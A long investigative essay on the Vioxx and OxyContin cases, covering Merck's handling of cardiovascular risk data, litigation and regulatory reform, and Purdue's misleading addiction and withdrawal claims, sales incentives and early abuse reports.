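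Merck's central claim was that it first observed a difference in a placebo-controlled trial in September 2004, when it saw the APPROVe results. This is defensible if "difference" means an excess of confirmed clotting events, but it isn't true of deaths. In April 2001, Merck's own statistician had reported nearly three times as many deaths on Vioxx as on placebo.

The two sides were also arguing about different decisions. Someone who wanted proof before withdrawing the drug could reasonably have waited in 2001, but warning doctors or running a trial to settle the question requires much less evidence. A relative risk of 1.35 with a confidence interval starting at 1.00, on top of VIGOR and a plausible mechanism, was a strong safety signal. Most of the blame for failing to act on it belongs to Merck, which had all the data, but some belongs to the FDA. Jüni and colleagues could do their analysis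 only because the agency had so many of the trial results in its files, and its own staff could have done the same calculations.

### The investigation Merck paid for

Merck's board set up a committee of outside directors in November 2004 to examine how senior managers had behaved. It hired John Martin, a former federal judge who had joined the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. His team of 14 lawyers and six assistants had access to Merck's employees and millions of pages of its documents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue* (2006), they spent 20 months and more than 53,000 hours and interviewed 115 people, though Insurance Journal (2006) gives the number of witnesses as more than 150. Merck paid between $21 million and $22 million for the investigation.

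Martin concluded that management had "acted with integrity" and found no basis for the charge that senior officials had knowingly put patients at risk to protect profits. According to a passage quoted by the blog Pharma-Mkting, none of the senior scientists at Merck's research division believed before APPROVe that Vioxx promoted clots. Scolnick, Gilmartin and others told the investigators that they or family members had taken the drug until the day Merck withdrew it.

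If that is true, it is good evidence that they thought Vioxx was safe, since people don't usually give their families a drug they suspect is dangerous. But in an email of March 2000, Scolnick attributed the heart attacks in VIGOR to the way Vioxx works. He may have changed his mind soon afterwards, when he saw the early heart data from the Alzheimer's trials. If so, Martin's conclusion is roughly right about most of the period, though not about the days after the VIGOR results arrived.

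The report did criticize Merck for errors, including public statements that played down the danger, according to FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, but Slams "Poor Judgment"*. Martin also objected to some of the marketing, including plans to win over sceptical doctors with grants and speaking engagements. He blamed these plans on the sales team and found no evidence that senior managers had encouraged them, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *'Merck Did Nothing Wrong,' Martin Report says* (2006).

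According to the same article, Merck never ran a trial comparing Vioxx with placebo specifically to measure heart risk because its researchers had decided that such a trial would be unethical. Leaving people with severe arthritis on placebo for years would be hard to justify, but Merck could have studied other patients, since it was already giving placebo to thousands of people without arthritis in APPROVe and the Alzheimer's trials. A better defence is that Merck expected those trials to answer the question. But relying on them made doctors and patients wait until 2004 for an answer, and Merck promoted the drug as safe for the heart in the meantime.

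Martin's findings warrant caution, partly because no one directly asked his team members whether they had conflicts of interest with Merck. Mark Lanier, a lawyer for patients suing the company, asked whether anyone would trust a jury he had paid $21 million. William Bowen, the director who chaired the committee, answered that Merck had no influence on the conclusions and that an earlier corporate investigation he did with Martin had reached unfavourable conclusions.

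Outsiders also can't check most of the underlying material. Patients' lawyers asked for the interview notes and drafts, arguing that the report was mainly publicity. Judge Eldon Fallon of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana refused their request in *In re Vioxx* (2007). He found that the investigation's main purpose was to help Merck with possible litigation, which protected the notes from disclosure. He also noted that the patients' lawyers had access to the same employees and documents. Merck said it would not rely on the report in court, so opposing lawyers never cross-examined its authors.

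The committee had asked whether senior people, in Bowen's words, "knowingly" put patients at risk. The honest answer could be no even if they had been seriously careless. People who sincerely believe their product is safe may see little reason to look for evidence that it isn't, especially when so much revenue depends on the drug.

### Merck's reply to its critics

The best-known argument between the two sides took place in the *BMJ* in 2007. Krumholz and three colleagues had published a critical history of Vioxx there, and all four had worked as consultants for people suing Merck. Ted Mayer, a lawyer for the company, replied in the responses to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* that Harlan Krumholz and his assistants would receive about $300,000 for their work on the lawsuits. He also made some points of substance:

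- Merck had given the urine study to the FDA before approval, and its researchers' results were already in print.
- About 60 trials with 10,000 patients had shown no statistically significant excess of clotting events before approval.
- Merck had presented the three late heart attacks from VIGOR at a public FDA meeting in February 2001.

All of this is evidence against the idea that Merck hid its data from the regulator at the time of approval. It is less useful for judging whether Merck drew the right conclusions from the data later, or described them fairly to doctors.

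Two of the critics, David Egilman and Adam Presler, then made a more serious accusation, that in December 1999, a week after VIGOR's monitoring board asked for an analysis of heart events, Merck removed 21 diagnoses from the list its outside specialists would judge and dated the change to October. Some of the diagnoses, such as heart failure, are not clotting events, so Merck may have had a legitimate reason to remove them, but a false date would be harder to explain. Egilman and Presler also said that the board's chairman owned Merck stock and that, 11 days before the trial ended, he signed a contract to advise Merck on marketing its COX-2 drugs. Both critics had worked for the plaintiffs, and Mayer worked for Merck, so readers have to judge the claims by the documents.

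### What juries decided

Merck had won more than two thirds of the cases that juries had decided by early 2007, and Mayer also argued that this could hardly have happened if the critics were right. A few months earlier, each side had won four cases, and more than 14,200 lawsuits were pending. In the first case to reach a jury, in August 2005, Texas jurors awarded $253 million to the widow of a man who had taken Vioxx. An appeals court later threw out the award because it found too little evidence that a clot had killed him.

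A win for Merck did not necessarily mean that the jury approved of its conduct. Each plaintiff also had to persuade the jury that Vioxx had probably caused one particular heart attack, and heart attacks are so common that this is difficult. If a drug has a relative risk of 2, half the heart attacks among its users would have happened anyway. In general, the share due to the drug is 1 minus 1 divided by the relative risk. APPROVe's figure of 1.92 for all clotting events gives 48%, just short of "more likely than not". For heart attacks alone the relative risk was about 2.5, which gives about 60%. For the first 18 months, the published figure of 1.18 gives only 15%, which is why Merck had so much riding on the timing. (These are averages, and a patient with no other risk factors would have a stronger case than a heavy smoker.)

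In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle around 50,000 lawsuits, according to the Associated Press' *Merck will pay $950M to settle Vioxx investigation* (2011). That averages about $97,000 per lawsuit. The settlement ended most of the cases without a finding on whether Merck had concealed the risk.

### What Merck admitted in 2011

Merck pleaded guilty in the federal criminal case to one misdemeanor count of misbranding, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion* (2011). It had promoted Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis for nearly three years before the FDA approved that use in April 2002. The plea did not concern heart attacks, and Merck did not admit any intent to defraud or mislead, which would have made the offence a felony.

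Merck settled the allegations about heart safety separately, in a civil agreement:

| Matter | How it ended | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before approval | Guilty plea to a misdemeanor | $321.6 million fine |
| Misleading statements by representatives about heart safety | Civil settlement, no admission | Part of $628.4 million |
| False statements about heart safety to state Medicaid agencies, which pay for poorer patients' drugs | Civil settlement, no admission | Part of $628.4 million |
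| Payment claims that resulted from the unapproved promotion | Civil settlement, no admission | Part of $628.4 million |

Bruce Kuhlik, Merck's general counsel, said the company had "acted responsibly and in good faith", including in what it said about the safety of Vioxx, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *Merck resolves previously disclosed seven-year investigation*. In the plea agreement (US Department of Justice, *Merck Plea*), the government promised not to bring further charges over facts it already knew about Merck's marketing of Vioxx or its reports to the FDA. No criminal court will therefore decide whether Merck's July 2001 report on the Alzheimer's deaths was misleading. The government's decision to settle after a seven-year investigation with access to internal documents suggests that prosecutors doubted they could prove an intent to deceive. It doesn't show that Merck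 was innocent, since prosecutors also settle cases they might win.

Investors had also sued, claiming that Merck misled them about the drug's safety and so inflated its share price. In January 2016 Merck agreed to pay them $830 million, again without admitting wrongdoing. Wealth Professional puts Merck's own legal costs at $1.9 billion. Those costs, the settlements and the fine total about $8.5 billion, or roughly three and a half years of Vioxx sales at their 2003 level.

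### What Congress changed in 2007

In the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of September 2007, Congress addressed several weaknesses that Vioxx had exposed, without trying to settle whether Merck had been dishonest. Most of the new rules would have been useful even if everyone at the company had acted in good faith.

The first problem was that outsiders couldn't see the results of many trials. The Act required companies to register most drug trials in a public database soon after enrolling the first patient, and to name the outcomes they planned to measure. For approved drugs, companies generally had to post results within a year of a trial's completion, including a table of serious adverse events. Merck's first Alzheimer's trial had ended by mid-2001, but the article about it did not appear until 2004. Had this rule applied, researchers would normally have had the main results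 by mid-2002. They still might not have seen every death, because regulations only began requiring companies to report deaths from any cause in 2016.

Congress also gave the FDA the power to order a study of an approved drug when there are signs of a serious risk and other ways of investigating it would not be enough. With that power, the agency could have used the VIGOR results to demand a heart safety trial of Vioxx in early 2001, whatever Merck thought it would signal to doctors. The trial would have taken years, so it might not have led to a much earlier withdrawal, but it would have been designed to measure heart risk from the start.

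The new power over labels would probably have helped soonest. Once the FDA tells a company about new safety information, the company has 30 days to propose a label change or explain why none is needed. If talks fail, the agency can order the change and fine a company that refuses. With these powers, the FDA could have imposed its own draft of the Vioxx label by the end of 2001 instead of negotiating until April 2002, but only if its reviewers had been willing to overrule Merck.

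Nissen told HealthDay in 2009 that the problems behind the Vioxx disaster "remain unresolved" and that a similar one could happen again. The Act did not change who does the research. Drug companies still design, pay for and run most trials of their own products, including those the FDA orders.

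## OxyContin's label and sales claims, 1995 to 2001

Purdue never ran a trial to test its most valuable claim about OxyContin, that the tablet was less addictive than other opioids, whereas Merck had large trials of Vioxx and disputed what they showed. The fullest record of how Purdue made this claim is the *Agreed Statement of Facts* filed in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia, which the company accepted in 2007 as part of a guilty plea. Prosecutors negotiated the text with Purdue, so it may omit facts that they couldn't prove or the company wouldn't concede. But it is stronger evidence than most of the Merck documents because Purdue agreed that its facts were true. It includes an admission that "certain PURDUE supervisors and employees" misled doctors on purpose. Three executives pleaded guilty alongside the company but did not agree that they had personally known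 all of these facts.

### A 12-hour tablet and the doctors who distrusted it

Oxycodone relieves pain in much the same way as morphine. An immediate-release tablet delivers its dose quickly, and patients take another about every six hours. OxyContin is a controlled-release tablet, which releases the drug slowly, so patients need it only twice a day. In one of Purdue's studies, some patients took 10 mg of OxyContin every 12 hours and others took 5 mg of immediate-release oxycodone every six. Both groups got 20 mg a day, but each OxyContin tablet held twice as much oxycodone as an immediate-release dose. Purdue later sold tablets of up to 160 mg.

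The slow release works only if the patient swallows the tablet whole. Crushing it releases the entire dose at once, and the first label warned that this could be toxic.

Purdue already sold a controlled-release morphine tablet, MS Contin, mainly for cancer pain. According to *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, the company developed OxyContin because MS Contin's patents would expire and cheap copies would follow. Arthritis, back pain and injuries offered a much larger market than cancer, if doctors would prescribe a strong opioid for them.

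In February and March 1995, Purdue paid for focus groups with about 40 family doctors, surgeons and rheumatologists. Marketplace's *How one sentence helped set off the opioid crisis* (2019) describes the 57-page report on these sessions. Some doctors said that OxyContin's "biggest negative" was its potential for abuse. None would use a Schedule II drug, the most tightly controlled kind that doctors can normally prescribe, for moderate pain unless the patient had cancer. Doctors in Texas were especially wary because the state required a three-part form for each such prescription, with one copy for regulators. *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis*, drawing on Purdue documents from several state lawsuits, also found that Purdue's research had identified these forms as a deterrent.

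The report recommended promoting OxyContin for severe pain only, staying out of states with three-part forms, and running clinical studies in patients without cancer. If Purdue could show that people were less likely to abuse OxyContin, long-term sales for non-cancer pain might rise dramatically. So Purdue knew before the launch that a claim of lower abuse would be worth a lot of money and that it needed studies to support the claim.

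Purdue didn't run studies of how easily OxyContin could be abused. Robert Reder, a former vice president at Purdue, testified in 2003 that such studies were unnecessary because the law already defined OxyContin as a Schedule II drug with a recognised potential for abuse. That would be a good reason if Purdue had sold OxyContin as just as easy to abuse as other Schedule II opioids, but it sold the drug as safer, and the Schedule II classification doesn't support that claim.

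### What the approval studies showed

Purdue applied for approval of OxyContin on 28 December 1994. Its clinical studies showed that OxyContin taken every 12 hours was as safe and effective as immediate-release oxycodone taken every six. Purdue did not claim in the application that OxyContin was safer or more effective than other painkillers. It had no clinical studies showing that OxyContin was less addictive, that people were less likely to abuse it or divert it to illegal use, or that it caused less tolerance (the need for growing doses) or withdrawal.

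Taking fewer pills benefits patients, especially those who would otherwise wake in pain at night. In the FDA's medical review, completed in October 1995 with Purdue's assistance, the reviewer found OxyContin's side effects similar to those of immediate-release oxycodone and wrote, "I would not allow a 'better' claim." A companion review of effectiveness found some evidence that certain patients might have fewer acute side effects, but not enough to call OxyContin superior. It found no significant advantage apart from less frequent dosing and advised that "care should be taken to limit competitive promotion."

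Some Purdue supervisors and employees saw these reviews, which did not bind the company. No one among them could honestly have believed that the FDA had found OxyContin safer than its competitors.

The FDA approved OxyContin on 12 December 1995 for moderate to severe pain that called for an opioid "for more than a few days". That wording was broad enough to cover years of treatment for back pain. A Businessweek reporter argues in *FDA calls OxyContin approval "illegal." What now?* (2025) that the approval let Purdue promote higher doses and longer use than its trials had tested.

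### The reduced abuse liability statement

The first label also stated that delayed absorption, which OxyContin provided, "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". Abuse liability means how likely people are to take a drug for its high. According to Advisory Board (2018), the statement rested on the FDA's assumption that people who misuse drugs prefer painkillers that give a faster high.

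The theory is plausible for tablets swallowed whole, but people looking for a high have no reason to take them that way. The label's warning about crushing showed them how to get the whole dose at once. In GAO's *Prescription Drugs* (2003), FDA officials called the wording "unfortunate" but said it reflected what was known at the time. They said the agency had not recognised that people could dissolve the tablets and inject the drug.

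According to prosecutors cited by Advisory Board, two Purdue leaders received an older journal article within five months of OxyContin's approval about people extracting morphine from MS Contin tablets to inject. They were Richard Sackler, a member of the family that owned the company, and Howard Udell, its general counsel. MS Contin was also a slow-release drug, so the article gave Purdue direct evidence against the theory that slow release reduces abuse.

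Nobody has established who wrote the sentence. It was not in a December 1994 draft label, but it appeared in August 1995, a few months after the focus groups, among changes in a draft that Purdue sent back to the FDA. Purdue told Marketplace that the FDA had suggested the sentence and that the focus groups had no influence on it. Reder also thought it came from the FDA. In another deposition he acknowledged writing the words "delayed absorption" in a draft, but believed he had done so while on the phone with the agency. According to GAO, the slow release led the FDA to include the wording, which gives Purdue's version some support. The timing fits the suspicion that Purdue wanted a sentence to answer the doctors' main worry, but doesn't prove it.

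A careful doctor might have ignored the sentence, because it stated only a belief and the same label said that OxyContin's abuse liability was similar to morphine's. But few doctors study a whole label, and most who heard about the sentence probably heard about it from a sales representative.

### The FDA reviewer who joined Purdue

Curtis Wright, a medical officer, led the FDA's review of OxyContin. He testified that he did not remember who had written the sentence and called it "an extremely weak statement about a class of drugs". He left the FDA for another drug company, then joined Purdue in 1998. His first-year pay package there was at least $379,000, roughly three times his previous salary, according to a 2006 prosecutors' memo that Bustle cites from Patrick Radden Keefe's New Yorker reporting. Prosecutors also found significant impropriety in how he had handled the application. Pink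 Sheet's *Javenlin hires former FDA director* reports that he had been deputy director of the FDA division responsible for painkillers and worked on risk assessment at Purdue until he left in June 2005.

A job that began at least two years after the approval doesn't prove there was a deal, and the review Wright led contains the clearest refusal to accept a claim that OxyContin was "better". But officials have a reason to accommodate the companies they regulate if they know those companies may later hire them. The prosecutors' finding is more troubling than the job because it concerns what Wright did while still at the FDA.

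### How representatives enlarged the claim

Purdue supervisors told representatives to use the reduced abuse liability statement in their sales pitches. The company admitted that some representatives then told doctors much more than the label said:

- OxyContin did not cause a "buzz" or euphoria, or caused less of it than other opioids.
- It was less addictive than immediate-release opioids, and people were less likely to abuse or divert it.
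- Doctors could use it to "weed out" addicts and drug seekers.
- Patients could stop taking it abruptly without withdrawal and would not develop tolerance.

A Tennessee doctor described one of these conversations in an affidavit. He said a Purdue representative told him that OxyContin's formulation made it less likely to addict patients, and that the company had instructed her to say so. When she repeated the claim on a later visit, in March 2000, they ended up shouting at each other. Asked about this under oath, she said it was not her practice to discuss addiction.

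Senior people at Purdue supported the same message. In 1997 Merck Medco, a large prescription benefit manager then owned by Merck, was warning doctors that chronic pain patients might abuse OxyContin. Axios' *New court documents show former Purdue Pharma chief's role in marketing OxyContin* reports that Richard Sackler proposed responding with presentations to tell doctors that controlled-release pills were "less prone" to addiction, abuse and diversion than other opioids.

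Purdue also trained representatives to say that oxycodone was difficult to extract from OxyContin for injection, and some of them told doctors this. In Purdue's own study, however, a simple procedure recovered about 68% of the oxycodone from a crushed 10 mg tablet. This is about 6.8 mg, more than a 5 mg immediate-release tablet contains. The *Agreed Statement of Facts* gives no extraction figure for other tablets, so the result doesn't show that extraction from OxyContin was as easy as from them. It also gives no date for the study. But a doctor who heard the claim would have assumed that OxyContin protected against injection, and the study showed that it offered little protection.

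The sales force also used an invented graph. In October 1995, Purdue asked the FDA's advertising division to comment on a leaflet that claimed OxyContin gave "fewer 'peaks and valleys'" in the blood than immediate-release oxycodone. The leaflet's graph showed only OxyContin, on a logarithmic scale, which makes swings look smaller. A fall from 20 to 10, for example, takes up half the height of a graph with an ordinary scale from 0 to 20, but only about 15% of one with a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100. The division suggested that Purdue show both drugs so readers could judge the comparison, but Purdue deleted the claim instead.

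Three years later, in December 1998, a pharmacist whom Purdue had hired to help train its district sales managers repeated the claim, telling them that OxyContin had significantly fewer peaks and troughs and so caused less euphoria and abuse. The accompanying graph did not use the clinical data. From about 1999, Purdue let some new representatives draw their own versions during training at headquarters. These showed other opioids swinging between euphoria and pain, while OxyContin did not. Some representatives used similar graphs with doctors until mid-2001.

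The people behind the 1998 training may not have known why Purdue had dropped the claim in 1996. But the company had measurements of both drugs, and there is no innocent reason to replace them with a drawing, since Purdue could have shown doctors the data if the data had clearly shown OxyContin's advantage.

In November 2000, after reports of abuse had reached several parts of the company, Purdue staff amended the reduced abuse liability statement to cover OxyContin only "when used properly for the management of pain". The change made the statement nearly meaningless, since a person who uses a drug properly for pain is by definition not abusing it. Representatives continued to use the statement to tell doctors that the drug was less addictive.

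### Doctors who thought oxycodone was weaker than morphine

Oxycodone is about twice as potent as morphine, so half as many milligrams have the same effect. Many doctors thought it was weaker than morphine, perhaps because they knew it from combination pills such as Percocet, which contain small doses.

In May 1997, Michael Friedman, Purdue's head of sales and marketing, wrote to Richard Sackler about this mistake. Pacific Standard's *Divulged Private Emails Show Purdue Pharma's Deception About the Strength of OxyContin*, a republished ProPublica investigation, quotes the exchange from a sealed deposition. Friedman thought it would be "extremely dangerous" to make doctors think the drug was as strong as morphine or stronger so early in the product's life. "I do not plan to do anything about that," he wrote. Sackler agreed. A few days later another Purdue official, Michael Cullen, told Sackler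 that doctors' belief that OxyContin was weaker than morphine had led them to use it much earlier for non-cancer pain. Cullen advised taking care not to change that belief. Sackler answered that Cullen had the issue "well in hand".

In his 2015 deposition, Sackler said that "stronger" in these emails meant more frightening, not more potent. Doctors associated morphine with dying patients, and Purdue didn't want OxyContin to carry that stigma. He and the company also pointed out that the label gave the correct potency.

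This is partly right. Fear of morphine left some patients in needless pain, and a company has no duty to advertise its product as frightening. But Cullen was describing doctors who prescribed OxyContin instead of Percocet and codeine because they thought it was weaker than it was. Some of their caution about morphine was sensible and applied equally to oxycodone. Purdue knew that doctors were misjudging a dangerous drug and that their mistake increased sales.

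### Withdrawal in the osteoarthritis study

People who take opioids for weeks can become physically dependent, which means they feel ill from withdrawal if they stop suddenly. Addiction is different because it involves compulsive use despite harm. Doctors can usually limit withdrawal by tapering the dose, but a patient who isn't warned about it may keep taking the drug just to avoid feeling ill.

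A study of low-dose OxyContin in osteoarthritis patients gave Purdue some evidence about withdrawal symptoms. Retraction Watch's *JAMA journal won't retract oxycodone paper despite author request, citing no 'falsification'* puts the number of patients at 133. A later Purdue review counted 106, probably those who entered the long-term phase. Of these, 32 dropped out because of adverse events, and 38 remained after a year. The study included scheduled breaks from the drug, called respites, which let the researchers see what happened when patients stopped taking it.

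Purdue sent the FDA a report on the study in January 1997. No investigator had reported "withdrawal syndrome" during the breaks, but 28 patients (26%) had symptoms, most often nervousness, insomnia, nausea, pain, anxiety, depression and diarrhea. Opioid withdrawal can cause all of these, although the return of arthritis pain or chance could also explain them.

In February 1999 a British affiliate sent Purdue a closer analysis. It listed eight patients in the study, and 11 in another, whose symptoms might have come from withdrawal. One of the 11 had needed treatment. The analysts thought the count might be too high, because returning pain might explain many of the symptoms. But they called withdrawal "a concern" and thought it "safer to over report, than under report" the problem.

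Purdue did not follow this advice. Its staff helped draft an article on the study, which appeared in the *Archives of Internal Medicine* in March 2000. The article described two patients who had withdrawal symptoms after abruptly stopping 60 or 70 mg a day, and it reported nervousness in nine patients and insomnia in eight during the breaks. But it did not mention the eight possible cases of withdrawal. It noted that nobody had reported withdrawal syndrome as an adverse event during the breaks, and concluded that patients on less than 60 mg a day could stop without tapering.

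The first half of that argument is literally true, because investigators had recorded the symptoms but not the diagnosis. The conclusion still doesn't follow. Doctors reading the article couldn't see the problem because they didn't know Purdue had an analysis linking some of the symptoms to withdrawal. That September, Barbara Apgar told family doctors in *Tips from Other Journals*, the digest in which Kirchner had discussed Vioxx, that the long-term phase had raised no clinically significant safety concerns.

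In May 2000, however, Purdue's medical services department reported a patient who couldn't stop taking 10 mg every 12 hours without withdrawal symptoms. That is 20 mg a day, a third of the article's limit. The department had received at least three calls about this kind of problem in two days.

In June 2000, Purdue sent the article to its entire sales force with a "marketing tip" that repeated the claim about stopping without tapering. Some representatives exaggerated this claim, telling doctors that patients on less than 60 mg could always stop abruptly without withdrawal symptoms and would not develop tolerance.

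On 13 February 2001, Purdue supervisors received a new review of the study's withdrawal data. It found that several patients' records directly stated or implied withdrawal, and it listed 11 patients with possible symptoms during the breaks. Those 11 were about a tenth of the study's 106 patients and a larger share of those who took a break, who numbered fewer than 80 by the article's figures. On 28 March an employee asked a supervisor whether the data were worth writing up, or whether this would "add to the current negative press" and should wait. The supervisor replied, "I would not write it up at this point," and nobody did. Between the February review and the end of June, Purdue supplied 10,615 more copies of the article to its representatives.

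Finding possible withdrawal in 11 patients doesn't show how often withdrawal would occur in ordinary use, and some of the 11 may just have been in pain. An honest company could have published the list with those caveats. Purdue instead kept distributing an article after its own review had undermined the article's safety advice.

### The journal's refusal to retract

The article remains in the medical literature uncorrected, and other publications have cited it 247 times. On 29 July 2026 the psychiatrist Andrew Kolodny and seven other clinicians asked the journal, now called *JAMA Internal Medicine*, to retract the article, or to issue a formal correction if it would not. Kolodny (2026) argues that readers were entitled to assume the article included all the relevant safety data. Publishing guidelines allow a retraction when misrepresentation makes findings unreliable.

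In August the journal refused to retract the article, having already turned down two requests from Kolodny alone. According to Retraction Watch, the journal said it saw no evidence of fabrication or falsification and could not proceed unless all the surviving authors agreed. Two of them opposed a retraction. One was the rheumatologist Roy Fleischmann, who had signed the petition and then changed his mind. He said he had signed in haste, and that the article was "100% accurate" and discussed the possibility of dependence. He had earlier told Kolodny about testifying to a grand jury that he had not received all the information needed to write the publication correctly.

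The petition overstates one point when it says Purdue withheld the 2001 findings because it feared bad press. It was the employee who raised that fear, and the supervisor's reply gave no reason. Kolodny has also testified as an expert for people suing opioid makers. Neither point justifies the journal's position. An article can mislead even if its numbers are correct, and requiring every author's consent lets any one of them block a correction. The journal could at least attach a note about the 11 patients without accusing any author of misconduct.

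### Five sentences from 1980

Purdue also claimed more generally that opioids rarely cause addiction in patients with pain. Much of the support for this came from a 1980 letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom nearly 12,000 had received at least one dose of an opioid. They found only four well-documented cases of addiction among those with no history of it, or about one for every 3,000 patients given an opioid.

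The letter was five sentences long. It included patients who had received as little as one dose in hospital, and it did not report on anyone taking opioids for years at home. David Juurlink, a Toronto drug safety researcher, told The Christian Science Monitor (*The opioid epidemic may have started with a doctor's letter*) that hospital databases in 1980 were so limited that they could have missed cases of addiction, including any that doctors discovered after patients went home.

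In 2017, Juurlink, Pamela Leung and their colleagues found 608 citations of the letter, while other letters from the same period typically had about 11. Seventy-two percent of the citing articles used it as evidence that addiction was rare, and 81% didn't mention that the patients had been in hospital. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* notes that citations more than doubled in 1996, the year OxyContin went on sale. The researchers believed the citation pattern had contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears about long-term use, according to The Cullman Times' *How the opioid crisis traces back to a five-sentence scholarly letter*. The journal has since added a warning note to the letter, a step that William Becker, a Yale physician, described in the *BMJ* as unprecedented.

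Citation counts can't show how many doctors changed their prescribing because of the letter. They also can't show that Purdue caused the 1996 jump, since authors would have written many of that year's articles before the launch. Federal pain treatment guidelines from the early 1990s had already relied on the letter. Wright, then a Purdue executive, cited those guidelines in 2003 when he testified that he still believed addiction to OxyContin was rare (ProMarket).

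The first OxyContin label said that addiction was rare when doctors used opioids legitimately to treat pain. A sales representative who repeated this may well have believed it, and the FDA shares the blame. But in a 1998 Purdue promotional video, a doctor gave a specific figure, saying that opioids cause addiction in fewer than 1% of patients. A 1999 video for waiting rooms repeated the figure. Purdue distributed 15,000 copies of the first video and gave its representatives 14,000 copies of the second. The FDA told GAO that nobody had substantiated the figure. Purdue also had not submitted the 1998 video to the agency, though regulations required it, and called this an oversight.

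Jick said in WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets* that none of his group's nearly 400 other papers on drug safety had ended up in such a "bizarre and unhealthy situation".

### What the sales were worth

OxyContin's sales grew about thirtyfold between 1996 and 2001. The table uses GAO's figures.

| Year | Sales | Prescriptions | Purdue sales positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $45 million | 0.3 million | 318 |
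| 1997 | $125 million | 0.9 million | 319 |
| 1998 | $286 million | 1.9 million | 377 |
| 1999 | $555 million | 3.5 million | 471 |
| 2000 | $982 million | 5.9 million | 671 |
| 2001 | $1,355 million | 7.2 million | 766 |

(Abbott Laboratories provided at least 300 more representatives each year under an agreement to promote the drug jointly.)

Purdue agreed that it had received about $2.8 billion from OxyContin between January 1996 and June 2001, the period of the misbranding. By 2001 the drug accounted for 90% of Purdue's prescription sales. Merck was a large company with many other products, but Purdue could hardly have discouraged doctors from prescribing OxyContin without endangering its whole business.

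Representatives also had a large personal stake in sales. Total bonuses tied to OxyContin rose from about $1 million in 1996 to about $40 million in 2001. The average representative in 2001 earned a salary of $55,000 and a bonus of $71,500, so more than half of their pay depended on sales. The highest bonus was nearly $240,000. Bonuses could depend on the increase in a single doctor's prescriptions, until Purdue limited this in 2001 after meeting with federal prosecutors. A representative could therefore lose a lot of money by telling a keen prescriber about withdrawal or abuse.

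Purdue also paid for more than 40 conferences, mostly at resorts, where over 5,000 doctors, pharmacists and nurses learned about pain treatment and could train as speakers. Patients redeemed about 34,000 coupons for a free first prescription. In 1998 and 1999 that prescription lasted 30 days, which is long enough for some people to become physically dependent.

It's impossible to say how much of the $2.8 billion came from false claims. Many patients had badly treated pain, and medical organisations were urging doctors to take it more seriously. Non-cancer pain's share of OxyContin prescriptions rose from 73% in 1997 to 85% in 2002, but it also rose from 46% to 72% for Duragesic, a competing opioid, and from 42% to 65% for morphine products. So doctors would probably have prescribed more opioids for non-cancer pain even if Purdue had been honest. However, Purdue contributed to this wider trend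 by funding over 20,000 educational programs on pain.

In July 2001 the FDA removed the reduced abuse liability statement from the label and added a boxed warning. It also replaced the assurance that addiction was rare with a statement that no data existed to establish how often it occurred. The number of prescriptions barely grew in 2002, but sales rose 13%, to $1.54 billion.

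## From the first abuse reports to Purdue's dissolution, 1997 to 2026

On 28 August 2001, six weeks after OxyContin's label gained its boxed warning, three Purdue executives testified under oath at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in Pennsylvania. They were chief operating officer Michael Friedman, general counsel Howard Udell and senior physician Paul Goldenheim. In Maine, Appalachia and elsewhere, people were crushing OxyContin tablets to swallow, snort or inject the whole dose at once, and some had died. Whether Purdue had responded quickly enough depended on when it learned of the abuse.

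Friedman wrote in his statement that Purdue first learned of OxyContin abuse in early April 2000, when Maine newspapers reported that people were using the drug recreationally. He also wrote that Purdue knew of no unusual abuse in 17 years of selling MS Contin, its older slow-release morphine tablet, and so had no reason to expect any with OxyContin. Udell told the committee that before the press reports from Maine, "we didn't know about it".

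Friedman was more careful when he answered questions, saying that Purdue had seen "very little evidence" of OxyContin abuse until around 2000. A company with a handful of earlier reports could honestly say that, but not that it first heard of abuse in April 2000.

### What had reached them by then

Federal prosecutors in Virginia began demanding Purdue's records in December 2002. In 2006 they described what they had found in a confidential memorandum of about 120 pages. Meier (2018), in *Origins of an Epidemic*, an article for the *New York Times*, reported its contents:

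| Date | What reached Purdue | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| May 1996 | A company scientist's finding that drug users online discussed MS Contin as a source of morphine | Several members of the Sackler family |
| March 1998 | Newspaper articles about MS Contin abuse in the Vancouver area and the drug's street price | Seven Sacklers, from Udell |
| Early 1999 | Mentions on the internet of people abusing Purdue's opioids | Udell, who told another official |
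| 1999 | Chat-room accounts of snorting OxyContin | Richard Sackler, then Purdue's president |
| Late 1999 | A proposal for a crisis plan, after police arrested a Florida doctor over illegal prescribing | Friedman |
| June 2000 | A marketing executive's account of past MS Contin abuse | Friedman, who forwarded it to Udell |

Prosecutors also searched the notes that sales representatives wrote after visiting doctors and other medical professionals, and found 117 from 1997 to 1999 that contained the words "street value", "crush" or "snort". That number is the best known in the memorandum, though not the best evidence. Purdue had between 319 and 471 sales positions in those years. If each representative made only five visits a day, the company would have accumulated more than a million notes, and the 117 would be about one in 10,000. Some of the 117 may have been innocent, such as a reminder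 to a doctor that patients must not crush the tablets. But a search for three terms would also miss notes that described abuse in other words, such as one about forged prescriptions or a waiting room full of addicts. The notes show that some of the sales force had heard about abuse, but not that anyone senior read them.

The reports that reached headquarters are harder to explain away. Within a short period in 1999, company officials learned of a Pennsylvania doctor who had stopped prescribing OxyContin because patients were altering their prescriptions, a Massachusetts man who told police he preferred to crush and sniff the drug, and the robbery of a Maryland pharmacy. Udell also received a forwarded message from a drug investigator near Cincinnati saying that OxyContin abuse was increasing. Jim Speed, a sales representative in Florida, wrote that year that "we have a credibility problem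 with our product".

J. David Haddox, a Purdue executive, proposed the crisis plan, but Friedman rejected it. "I simply do not want us to overreact to this specific story," Friedman replied, adding that the arrest was not part of a repeated pattern. He may have believed this, but other doctors around the country had also been arrested by then. His reply also shows that he was discussing OxyContin's illegal use months before April 2000.

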